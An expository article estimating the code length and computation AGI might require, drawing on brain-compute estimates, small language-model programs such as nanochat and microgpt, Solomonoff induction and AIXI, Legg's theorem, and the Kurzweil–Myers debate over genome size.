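# How Much Code and Computation Artificial General Intelligence Requires: Simple Neurons and Biological Detail

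## The question, its units and the parts of a neuron

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do about the full range of cognitive tasks that a person can, though definitions differ. Nobody knows how long a program or how powerful a computer such a machine would need. The human brain is the only system that everybody agrees can do the full range, so most estimates start there. Researchers count the brain's parts and signals, decide how much arithmetic would stand in for each, and multiply. The mathematician John von Neumann published an early estimate in 1958, and many others have followed.

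*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, collects estimates from the literature that range from about 10¹² operations per second (a one followed by twelve zeros) to 10⁴³. Most of that gap comes from disagreement about how much of a neuron's internal activity a machine would have to reproduce. Uncertainty about the number of neurons explains almost none of it. Estimates that treat a neuron as roughly adding up its inputs fall near the bottom of the range, while the top figure is for simulating the random behavior of single molecules.

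### Four quantities that come apart

"How big is the program?" can refer to any of four things. Code is the instructions people write. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a learning system adjusts during training, and they store what it has learned. Running computation is the arithmetic per second needed to operate the finished system at human speed, and training computation is the total arithmetic used to produce it. The usual unit of arithmetic is the FLOP, one operation (such as an addition or a multiplication) on two numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of those operations per second.

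The four quantities can differ widely, as a small chatbot shows. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, released *nanochat*, a program that trains a language model and then lets the user talk to it. The program is 8,304 lines long, or about 334,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. One model that Karpathy trained with it has 1.9 billion parameters. Training used 38 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), took about 33 hours on eight rented chips, and cost around $800.

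*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, explains that each parameter in a model of this kind uses 2 FLOP per token processed, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about three times as much computation, because the software must also work backward through the network to calculate how each parameter should change. Total training computation is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens, a rule of thumb still used in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). It leaves out some smaller computations but is close enough here.

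| Quantity | Karpathy's 1.9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Code | 8,304 lines |
| Parameters | 1.9 × 10⁹ |
| Running computation | about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP per token, or 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten tokens per second |
| Training computation | about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

At two bytes each, the parameters take up 3.8 gigabytes, more than 11,000 times the size of the code. The code also barely changes with the size of the model or the amount of training computation. Karpathy's $100 version uses the same program with about a tenth of the training computation. To train a larger model, the user downloads more text, increases the depth setting and adjusts another setting so that the work fits in memory.

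There are two reasons not to make too much of the 8,304 lines. The model is weak, and Karpathy compares talking to the $100 version to talking to a kindergartener. The program also relies on PyTorch, a large library of ready-made code, as Willison (2025) noted in *nanochat*. The reliance on PyTorch is a minor concern, because Karpathy's February 2026 post *microgpt* presents 200 lines of plain Python that train and run a tiny network of the same family without any outside library. The network has 4,192 parameters, learns from a list of 32,000 names and generates new ones such as "karia". The program is extremely slow because it handles one number at a time. Karpathy maintains that none of the differences between it and ChatGPT alter the core algorithm. He may well be right, but there are many differences (filtered data, routines for particular chips, training across thousands of processors),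 and a good part of them are themselves code.

Training a model also takes far more computation than running it once. Training the $800 model took as much arithmetic as producing about 114 billion tokens with it. Carlsmith gives an older example, an image classifier that took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and uses about 10¹⁰ per picture. Counts of the brain's signals are most directly relevant to the computation needed for running, and they don't measure how much is needed to find the right parameters.

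### Repeating a unit and complicating it

Karpathy's 200-line program shows that computation can grow greatly while the code barely changes. Its network is a stack of layers, each with 3,072 parameters, plus 1,120 parameters outside the stack. The published version has one layer. Changing that "1" to "100" adds two characters to the program, but the network then has 308,320 parameters and needs roughly 74 times as much arithmetic per token.

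Now suppose a programmer keeps the number of layers the same but replaces every multiplication with a small simulation that takes a thousand operations. The programmer writes the simulation only once, in perhaps a page of code, but the computation rises about a thousandfold.

The same reasoning applies to a brain-like program made of many similar units:

running computation = number of units × updates per second × FLOP per update

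The code has to describe the unit, give a rule for connecting the units and state how many there are. Stating the number adds little code, since 86 billion takes only eleven digits. If neurons are simple, the program can be short and the computation moderate. More complicated neurons make the program somewhat longer but can increase the computation enormously, so the dispute over biological detail is mostly about computation.

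This fails if the units come in a great many kinds, or if no short rule produces the connections. Then somebody has to supply the details, which can be called either code or data. Members of an AGI mailing list argued about this in April 2007, using the example of Blue Brain, a project to simulate brain tissue in fine biological detail. Eugen Leitl held that its complexity was all in the data and that there was almost no code compared with the clever algorithms of classical AI. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, agreed that the complexity was in the data but would not call the model simple. He pointed out that nerve fibers from the eye run only to certain brain structures, and that anyone building a working brain simulation has to put in that inborn wiring. Leitl answered that a simulation covering seconds or minutes can start from the finished anatomy and ignore how it came about.

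Both seem right, but they are describing different programs. One program simulates a brain that somebody has already measured, so its code can be short, though its data is vast. The other has to grow or learn its own organization, so its inborn part counts as part of the program, which is why the size of the genome is relevant. Richard Loosemore, replying to both, added that the data would have to include more than a wiring map. He argued that aliens who traced every cable in a chess-playing supercomputer would have learned virtually nothing about how it played chess.

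### Neurons and synapses

A neuron is a cell that specializes in sending and receiving signals. Most of its inputs arrive on the dendrites, which branch out from the cell body like a tree. A single long fiber, the axon, carries the output away and splits at its far end into many terminals.

Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms different inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. Inputs push the voltage up or down. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms rush in, and the voltage jumps for about a thousandth of a second. This jump, called a spike, is all-or-nothing and travels down the axon to the terminals.

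A terminal usually meets another neuron's dendrite at a synapse, where a very narrow gap separates the two cells. An arriving spike lets calcium into the terminal, which can trigger the release of neurotransmitters, chemicals that drift across the gap and bind to receptors on the second neuron. The receptors open channels that change that neuron's voltage, moving it toward or away from its threshold depending on the synapse. The expected size of this voltage change is the synaptic weight. It changes with the past activity of both neurons and is the brain's closest counterpart to a parameter in an artificial network.

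This account suggests a simple model, the point neuron, which has no spatial structure. It adds up the weights of the synapses that have just received spikes and fires if the total passes a threshold, so it needs only about one addition per arriving spike. The model omits whatever the branches of the dendrites do with their inputs before these reach the cell body, along with slower chemical signals and any contribution from the brain's other cells. It is hard to test whether those omissions matter because, as Carlsmith reports, nobody can record from or stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once, so nobody has measured the complete relation between one neuron's inputs and its output.

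The standard count of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 study of four male brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) objected that four brains cannot support so exact a number and calculated that the data fit any average between 73 and 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count by the same method that Goriely could find, from five elderly women, gave 61 to 73 billion. Lent, whose group made that second count, still defended the usual figure in a 2025 reply in the same journal, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. The dispute hardly matters for estimates of computation, since the whole disputed range spans less than a factor of two. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, puts about 16 billion of the neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The brain also has about 84 billion cells that are not neurons.

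Synapses are harder to count, because only an electron microscope shows them and they begin to decay soon after death. The textbook range, which Carlsmith adopts, is 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in the whole brain. A 2022 review, *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches*, gives a figure well above that range, about 30,000, for one pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex. It also estimates that the cortex alone has about 10¹⁴ spines, the tiny knobs on dendrites where many synapses sit. If so, the whole brain probably has somewhat more than 10¹⁴ synapses, the bottom of the textbook range.

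### What FLOP/s leaves out

FLOP/s measures only arithmetic. A computer must also store numbers and move them to the circuits that do the arithmetic, and this often limits its performance.

When a language model writes text for a single user, the chip has to fetch every parameter from memory for each token, and it uses each one in just two operations. With two-byte parameters, that is one FLOP per byte fetched. Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, can perform up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but its four stacks of memory can deliver only about 1.2 × 10¹² bytes per second, even at the top speed listed in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026). The arithmetic circuits would therefore sit idle about 99 percent of the time. Serving many users together reduces this idle time a good deal, because the chip can use each fetched parameter for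 all of them.

Ma and Patterson at Google report that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves in and out of memory) rose only 17-fold. According to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), sustained memory bandwidth, not peak FLOP/s, determines how fast a model can produce text in interactive use.

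Brain simulations have the same problem. Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network on the scale of the human brain. Storing its synaptic weights would have required about 10,000 terabytes, more memory than was available, so the program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. A real brain keeps each weight in the synapse that uses it, so it doesn't have to fetch weights from a separate memory.

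Carlsmith's estimates assume that memory and communication are good enough to keep the arithmetic circuits busy. This makes the question manageable, but it also means that a computer whose advertised FLOP/s matches an estimate for the brain might still be unable to do the brain's work.

### Enough is not the same as the minimum

Carlsmith explains what a brain-based estimate can establish by comparing it to building a bridge. Someone wants to bridge a river and wonders whether they have enough bricks. Only one such bridge exists. If it is made of brick, they can count the bricks. If they count 100,000, they know that 100,000 are enough, but they don't know the minimum, because a cleverer design might need far fewer.

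The brain doesn't run on FLOPs, so Carlsmith avoids talk of its "FLOP/s equivalent" and asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to do the same job. Similarly, one can ask how many bricks it would take to do the job of a steel bridge's steel, but the question of how many bricks are "equivalent" to the bridge has no clear answer. Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, which could be very hard to find.

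For some tasks, the amount of computation that is enough may be close to the minimum required. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on Carlsmith's project, expected that the brain performs at least a few tasks nearly optimally while using most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate the idea. An estimate can also be too low if the model behind it leaves out something in the neuron that matters to the task.

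"The task" here means turning certain inputs into certain outputs. Carlsmith's examples include reading a description of a hard software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it, and reviewing a scientific paper as well as an average referee would. If a task also needs a body, the estimate covers only the brain's share of the work. The question excludes consciousness and moral status, so a machine that did everything a person can do but felt nothing would count as a success. The machine also doesn't have to be a copy of a particular person. Preserving someone's memories and character might require reproducing much more of the brain than writing good code does.

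## How long the program would be: theorems, programmers' estimates and working code

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing estimated how many programmers it would take to write a thinking machine's program by hand. The machine would have to play the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

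Estimates of the brain's storage at the time ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing favored the low end and suspected that most of the storage held visual impressions. He would have been surprised if playing the imitation game took more than 10⁹ bits, at least against a blind man. That is half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and about 6,000 times the storage of the computer then running at Manchester. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty workers might write a program that size in fifty years if they discarded nothing.

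Turing's sum is right, but only just: 60 workers × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits is 1.1 × 10⁹. With 250 working days a year, the job would take 80 people. If Turing meant decimal digits, each worth about 3.3 bits, 17 people could do it without holidays. At eight bits per character, 10⁹ bits is 125 million characters. Karpathy's *nanochat* averages about 40 characters per line, which would make that roughly three million lines.

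Those three million lines would have to hold everything the machine knew and its rules for thinking. Turing wanted a faster method and proposed writing a program for a child's mind, then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, and hoped that the mechanism would be easy to program. He thought teaching the machine might take about as much work as teaching a human child. He did not expect the first child program to be a good one, so the experimenter would try one, see how well it learned and change it. Turing likened this to evolution, but expected it to go faster because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy.

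Turing never estimated the length of the child program, and he recognized that it might not be short. One option was to build in a complete system of logical inference, with definitions and propositions filling most of the machine's storage. He also saw that rewards and punishments alone would teach very slowly, because each one conveys at most about one bit. At one per second, a machine would need more than thirty years to acquire 10⁹ bits. Turing concluded that the teacher needed another channel of communication, such as language.

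### General learners with very short definitions

In theory, a program that starts with no knowledge and learns almost anything can be extremely short. The theory uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A million alternating zeros and ones have a low Kolmogorov complexity, because a tiny program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list of results can print them.

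In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used program length to define an ideal method of prediction. Given a string of bits x, the method considers every program whose output begins with x and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) states the method in two formulas, where |p| is the length of program p in bits and xa is the string x followed by the symbol a:

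P(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x

P(a comes next, given x) = P(xa) / P(x)

Suppose the string so far is 010101 and only two programs fit it. One is 10 bits long and continues with 0, while the other is 13 bits long and continues with 1. The shorter program gets eight times the weight, so the method gives 0 a probability of 8/9. If the next bit is 1, the method discards the shorter program. The real method does this with infinitely many programs.

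Solomonoff's method makes few mistakes on any sequence that a short program can generate. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) explains that a sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it, limits the method's total prediction error, however long the sequence continues. But no computer can carry out the method exactly, because it sums over infinitely many programs and no general procedure can tell which of them will ever produce more output.

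Marcus Hutter extended the method from prediction to action. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines an agent called AIXI in a single line. At each step k, AIXI takes an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. It continues until a final step m and chooses each action by this rule:

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−length of q)

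The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that might be generating AIXI's surroundings, and the last sum includes only programs that would produce the given observations and rewards in response to AIXI's actions. Shorter programs count for more, as in Solomonoff's method. The bracket adds up the rewards still to come. The alternating maximums and sums cover every possible future. At each step, the maximum selects the best action and the sum averages over what the surroundings might do. Hutter called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, but also wrote that it is more a definition than an algorithm, because a computer can only approach AIXI's choices in the limit.

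Hutter's 2007 paper *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a version called AIXItl that can, in principle, run on an ordinary computer. The user sets a maximum program length l and a maximum running time t. AIXItl searches for proofs that programs within those limits never overestimate their expected reward. At each step it runs every program it has found such a proof for and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest estimate. By Hutter's measure, AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof.

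AIXItl is a short program, because raising the limits t and l only means writing larger numbers into it. But its running time per step is proportional to t × 2^l. If l is 1,000 bits, the length of 125 typed characters, 2^l is about 10³⁰¹. The initial search for proofs takes even longer.

These constructions show that a general learner can be short if it has unlimited computation. They don't show how long a program must be to run at a useful speed, and the two lengths may differ a lot. Hutter noted that some tasks, such as computing the digits of π, can be done by a short, slow program or a long, fast one. Although he rejected the common view that intelligence is too complicated for a few formulas, he agreed that a practical system should start with special-purpose methods, probably many of them. He also took seriously the possibility that evolution, with its enormous computing power, had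 stored useful information in human genes that a short program could not rediscover in a reasonable time.

The working approximations of AIXI that Hutter reported in 2012 were much more modest. The best one replaced the set of all programs with a family of models from data compression, and the search through every future with a sampling method that had worked well for the board game Go. The same agent learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man without being told the rules. Hutter thought it would be sensational if one algorithm could learn all the arcade games of the 1980s.

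### Why powerful predictors must be complex

Solomonoff's method is short and general, but no computer can run it. Shane Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no method computers can run is equally short and general.

In Legg's setting, a predictor is a program that reads the bits of a sequence so far and guesses the next one. It has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allowed it unlimited time, memory and data. He proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least n bits, give or take a fixed constant.

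For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every step. A program runs the predictor, outputs the opposite of the bit it predicts, and repeats. This program is the predictor plus a few instructions, so the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence of about its own complexity, and only a complex predictor can handle all sequences up to a high complexity. Adding randomness to the predictions doesn't help, because the program can output whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability.

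The theorem concerns predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity, so it doesn't imply that AGI needs a great deal of code. Legg also showed that a simple predictor can learn some sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a sequence that repeats the same million random bits forever has a complexity of about a million bits, but a short program that looks for repetition will eventually learn it, because the data supplies those bits. Similarly, a short training program can produce a model with gigabytes of parameters. The code, the training data and the random numbers used in training are enough to rebuild that model, so most of its complexity can come from the data.

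Sequences that require a complex predictor are also extremely hard to compute. Legg proved that one short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large n. It can fail only on sequences that take even longer to compute, which Legg called practically impossible to compute. This program, too, is short because it uses an enormous amount of computation, far too much to be practical. To make one guess after n bits of input, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. After only 100 bits, a single guess takes about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps.

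Legg's theorem would give a minimum code length for AGI only if people could learn to predict every sequence up to some high complexity, and they fall far short of that. Turing wrote a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds, and Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict new ones. A machine could do everything people do without being able to predict that program's replies either.

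Legg showed that, beyond a certain complexity, a formal system of mathematics cannot prove that any particular predictor can learn to predict every computable sequence up to that complexity, even though such predictors exist. He therefore expected the development of very general prediction methods to become mainly experimental, and that expectation has held up well.

Some researchers now treat large language models as approximations of Solomonoff's method. Li and Teng proved in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that a predictor whose probabilities stay close enough to the ideal ones has a limit on its total error. But *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison outright, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* points out that Solomonoff's method has no training stage, so it can't describe ideal training. Even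 if the comparison is sound, we can't infer from a limit on error how much code a good approximation needs.

### One principle or many mechanisms

Since the theorems don't settle how long a practical program would be, people have relied on judgment. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky thought there was no single principle to find, writing that the trick "is that there is no trick." In his "Society of Mind" theory, intelligence comes from many simple processes that differ greatly from one another. Replying to reviewers in 1994, he noted that the brain has hundreds of regions with significantly different structures, and that many of them contribute to different mental activities. If a programmer had to write the mechanisms of each region separately, the program would be long.

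Michael Nielsen quotes both passages in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his 2015 online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, and finds the argument interesting but not compelling. He suggests that different brain regions might develop from common principles, much as comets and tides both follow from gravity. His best evidence is an experiment on newborn ferrets that Mriganka Sur's team reported in 2000. The team rerouted signals from the eyes to the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. That region then developed a map of neurons tuned to different orientations, similar to the one in the visual cortex but less orderly. The ferrets could also learn to respond to lights from different directions.

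The experiment suggests that one learning procedure can serve at least two senses, but Nielsen warns that it tested only very crude vision. Both regions also belong to the cortex, so the experiment provides little evidence about the many structures outside the cortex that Minsky had in mind. Nielsen also mentions behaviors found in every human culture, such as music and the use of pronouns, which some people take as evidence of specialized, inborn machinery.

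Nielsen prefers the idea of a simple algorithm, mainly because he thinks optimism makes for better research. That is a reason to look for one but not evidence that it exists, as he more or less admits. His estimate of the brain's complexity from the genome also leaves room for a lot of detail. He doubts that anyone will ever find a program of up to a thousand lines that "implements artificial intelligence," by which he means thinking at least as well as people do. He expects artificial intelligence to need many simple, powerful ideas, which puts him closer to Minsky than his stated preference suggests.

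John Carmack, a co-founder of the video game company id Software, gave a higher figure after leaving Meta to work on AGI full-time. In an early 2023 interview with Dallas Innovates, *John Carmack’s ‘Different Path’ to Artificial General Intelligence*, he predicted that the program would be "a few tens of thousands of lines of code" and that one person could write it. For comparison, he estimated that the Chrome browser has 20 to 30 million lines, more than anyone could type in a lifetime. He thought perhaps half a dozen insights were still missing.

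Carmack gave two reasons for his estimate of tens of thousands of lines. The first is that the part of human DNA responsible for the brain comes to about 40 megabytes. At 40 characters per line, that is a million lines, about thirty times too many. He added that DNA is "not tightly coded," but didn't estimate how much shorter a tight version would be. His second reason is better. The source code of systems such as GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold runs to thousands of lines, excluding the software libraries they use. Tens of thousands of lines would allow several times as much code for whatever those systems lacked. That is a reasonable guess from someone with long experience of writing large programs, but it assumes that the missing insights are as compact as the earlier ones.

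Thirty thousand lines of ordinary code is about 10⁷ bits, a hundredth of Turing's figure. The two estimates don't conflict, because Turing was counting a finished adult mind and Carmack was counting only the program that learns.

### Line counts of working programs

Karpathy has published several small programs that show how much code it takes to train a language model. *minGPT* defines a GPT-type network in about 300 lines. *nanoGPT*, which Willison described in January 2023 as about 600 lines of Python, has roughly 300 lines for the network and 300 for training. It reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in about four days on eight chips.

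The 8,304 lines of *nanochat* cover much more of the process. They include the code that splits text into tokens, several stages of training, a set of tests and a web page for chatting with the trained model. About 86 percent of the code is Python, and the web page makes up the largest share of the rest.

Language models need additional code to work as agents that carry out tasks on a computer. In a February 2026 post that Willison quoted, Karpathy put the core of one agent program, NanoClaw, at about 4,000 lines. NanoClaw relies on a model that someone else has trained.

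| Program | Lines | What the lines do |
|---|---|---|
| *microgpt* | 200 | Train and run a tiny network without outside libraries |
| *minGPT* | about 300 | Define a GPT network |
| *nanoGPT* | about 600 | Define and train a small GPT-2 |
| NanoClaw | about 4,000 (core only) | Let an existing model act as an agent |
| *nanochat* | 8,304 | Train, test and serve a small chatbot |

None of these programs is an AGI, and companies keep the code behind their strongest models private. But if Karpathy is right that everything beyond the 200 lines of *microgpt* is "just efficiency," and if a large enough model of this family could match human thinking, then a program well under Nielsen's limit of a thousand lines would be enough, though it would run slowly.

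At the speed *microgpt* trains on a laptop, the $800 *nanochat* model would take millions of years to train, compared with 33 hours on rented chips. By the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, *microgpt* uses roughly 2 × 10⁸ FLOP for a thousand training steps on names of about six letters. The blogger rezhajul says this takes about a minute on Karpathy's laptop. The *nanochat* model took 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Much of the difference in speed comes from the chips, but a programmer also needs a lot of code to use them.

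### What the line counts leave out

Much of that code is in libraries. *nanochat* comes with a separate 2,004-line file that only lists the outside packages it needs. Those packages depend on compilers, which translate the code into instructions for the chip, and on an operating system. Even *microgpt* needs the Python interpreter, which is a far larger program.

Line counts also leave out the work of preparing training data. *nanochat* downloads collections of text that the company Hugging Face had already prepared, so its 8,304 lines don't include the code for gathering and filtering them. Karpathy has argued, in a passage that Willison quotes, that the source code of a trained system includes the dataset that defines the desired behavior. On that view, *nanochat*'s source code is many gigabytes long. Hutter described the same problem with AIXI in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. He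 wrote that one could feed AIXI special-purpose algorithms as its first observations, but that it would be cheating to then claim that nobody had put any into the system.

Rewards are another omission. The last stage of training in *nanochat* rewards the model for solving grade-school math problems, and its score on a standard test rises from 4.6 to 7.6 percent. A few lines of code can check the answers to these problems. To reward a good review of a scientific paper, someone has to describe what makes a review good, collect many human judgments or train another model to judge. The one-line definition of AIXI contains a symbol for the reward but no rule for producing it. Hutter imagined a robot whose reward would depend on its battery, the condition of its body and signals from a teacher, and noted that without a teacher's guidance at the start, it would run out of battery.

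The counts also exclude the learned parameters, which take up far more space than the code.

The number of lines needed for the same task can also vary widely. *The Illustrated MicroGPT*, a walkthrough by the blogger emharsha1812, quotes Karpathy on cutting the program from 243 lines to 200 by simplifying one component. Wang (2026) reports that a newer version of *nanochat* handles training with low-precision numbers in about 150 lines, while the library torchao uses about 2,000. Kolmogorov complexity has a similar weakness, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. For example, *nanochat* would be one line long in a language with a built-in command for training a chatbot. Changing the language changes the shortest length by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a program of a billion bits but can be larger than the whole of a short one.

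So the difference between 200 lines and 600 means very little. Line counts are more useful for comparing a few thousand lines with many millions, provided that both programs rely on similar tools. In that sense the existing programs support Carmack over Minsky, because once the tools and data exist, the part specific to learning language is small enough for one person to write. Finding that code may still take years. Karpathy calls *microgpt* the product of a decade-long obsession with simplifying language models, and he was simplifying a design that other people had already discovered. Bytes are a better unit than lines for a comparison with the brain, because DNA can be measured in bytes but not in lines of code.

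## What the size of the genome says about the size of the program

Nearly all the instructions a child inherits are in its DNA, and biologists know how long human DNA is. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used that length to argue that a program for a human-level mind need not be enormous.

Every brain grows from a single fertilized egg. Before a brain has taken in anything from the outside world, its organization can come only from DNA, the rest of the egg, the mother's body, chance, and the laws of physics and chemistry. Chance adds no design, and a program can imitate it with a few lines that generate random numbers. The laws are the same in every cell, so a programmer needs to write them only once. A program that contained the DNA, a description of the egg and the womb, and a simulator of chemistry could therefore grow a newborn's brain, given enough computation. People could then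 educate it, as Turing proposed for his child machine. Apart from random details, the newborn's brain can't have a higher Kolmogorov complexity than that program.

Each base pair in DNA is one of four kinds, so it can be encoded in two bits. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, which come to 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes. At 40 characters per line, that is about 19 million lines of code, slightly less than Carmack's estimate for the Chrome browser.

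Kurzweil's figure is much lower. *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, by the biologist PZ Myers, quotes a press account of the calculation. Kurzweil starts with about 800 million bytes and reduces them to 50 million with lossless compression, which shortens a file without losing information. He assigns half of that to the brain and equates the remaining 25 million bytes with a million lines of code. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski reportedly agreed that a million lines might be enough. *One Half an Argument*, an earlier essay by Kurzweil on the website Edge, gives 23 million bytes. Its example of redundancy is the Alu sequence, which occurs hundreds of thousands of times in the genome.

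The compression step looks wrong. Copies of a repeated sequence pick up different mutations over millions of years, and a lossless file has to record all of them. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, classified as repeats 53 to 58 percent of the ape DNA they sequenced outside the sex chromosomes. If the human genome is similar, deleting every repeat would still leave more than 300 million bytes. A better defense of Kurzweil's figure is that the exact sequence of most human DNA seems to matter little to the body. If a tenth of the genome's sequence matters, that is 75 million bytes, not far from his 50 million. Assigning half of those bytes to the brain is also a guess. Many genes that the brain uses also serve other organs, and a program that needed such a gene would need all of it.

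### The difference between people and chimpanzees

Michael Nielsen makes a similar argument in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, but he counts only the DNA that differs between humans and chimpanzees. He puts the difference at roughly 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of it concerns the brain, so Nielsen assumes half. That leaves 125 million bits, about 16 million bytes, which he compares to the information in 30 King James Bibles.

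An adult brain's connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which, would take far more bits to describe. Nielsen allows ten numbers for each of 100 trillion connections and gets about 7 × 10¹⁶ bits, more than half a billion times the genetic figure. He concludes that the genes can hold only the brain's broad architecture and basic principles, and that a group of people could probably understand those.

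But 125 million bits is the size of a patch, a list of changes to an existing program. It would be enough only for someone who already had a working chimpanzee brain to apply it to. Nielsen acknowledges that chimpanzees are remarkable thinkers and that the key to intelligence may lie mostly in what they share with humans. He guesses that it doesn't, but he has little to support the guess.

Nielsen's count of differences is also too low. Yoo's team sequenced six ape species almost completely, including long repetitive stretches that earlier projects had left out. They compared the genomes and found that between 12.5 and 27.3 percent of an ape genome either failed to align or didn't match one-to-one. Even 12.5 percent is about 390 million base pairs, three times Nielsen's count.

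Most of the extra difference probably has little to do with the brain. Some of it is technical, because the copies of a repeated sequence are hard for software to match up. Even the two copies of the genome that one gorilla inherited from its parents don't match over nearly 14 percent of their length. Where human and chimpanzee DNA does line up, *MUMmer4*, a paper on alignment software, reports a difference of only 1.93 percent, or about 54 million base pairs. Some of the regions that are harder to align do seem to matter, though. Yoo's team identified human-specific genes linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex, including *SRGAP2C* and *NOTCH2NL*, which arose as altered copies of older genes. Altered copies take few bits to describe, since a program can refer to the original and list the changes.

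Tripling Nielsen's count raises his estimate to about 50 million bytes. The connectome is still nearly 200 million times larger, so his main conclusion holds.

### The dispute between Kurzweil and Myers

Myers called Kurzweil's premise "utterly false." He would call the genome the data and development the program. In his view, the genome contains molecular tools and some conditional logic that makes cells respond to their surroundings, and the brain then takes shape as cells interact.

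One of Myers's examples is RHEB, a small protein of 184 amino acids. Three base pairs specify each amino acid, so its sequence takes up 138 bytes of DNA. Myers says Kurzweil would count it as about 12 bytes, which is a little unfair, because compressing the genome saves space mainly on repeats. But nobody could work out what RHEB does from either byte count. Biologists needed experiments to find that it activates one protein complex and inhibits another, and so helps control how cells multiply.

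Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed deriving the brain's design from the genome, and had brought up the genome only to rebut the idea that a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He maintained that the genome limits how much information the brain contains before it interacts with its environment.

Some objections to Kurzweil concern the length of the program, while others concern its speed or the difficulty of writing it. The objection about proteins is mostly about speed. A program that grew a brain from DNA would have to calculate how proteins fold, move and bind in billions of cells over months of development, which would take an enormous amount of computation. But the code need not grow with the number of proteins, because the same laws apply to all of them. Chemistry is in effect the programming language of DNA, and switching to another language adds a fixed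 amount of code for an interpreter. Here the interpreter would be a chemistry simulator and a description of the egg and its surroundings. The description is necessary because, as *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* points out, a gene reliably yields its protein only in a normal environment with the right resources. Nobody has written such an interpreter, but it is hard to see why it would need trillions of lines.

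A practical program would skip the chemistry and state directly how neurons behave and connect. The objection then affects length, because the program would have to spell out effects that chemistry produces without extra instructions in the genome. The cell needs only 138 bytes to specify RHEB, but a programmer who wanted its effect on cell growth would have to write out the rule, which might take more space. On the other hand, many genes keep cells fed, repaired and dividing, and a program that only has to think needs nothing equivalent. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so Kurzweil's 25 million bytes could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

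In a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), Myers compared the genome to a computer chip. He argued that the number of transistors in an Intel processor doesn't show that operating systems and computer games must be small, and that a perfect emulator of the chip wouldn't include that software. The neurologist Steven Novella, in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), objected that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex organizes itself in response to sight, and the language areas need exposure to language.

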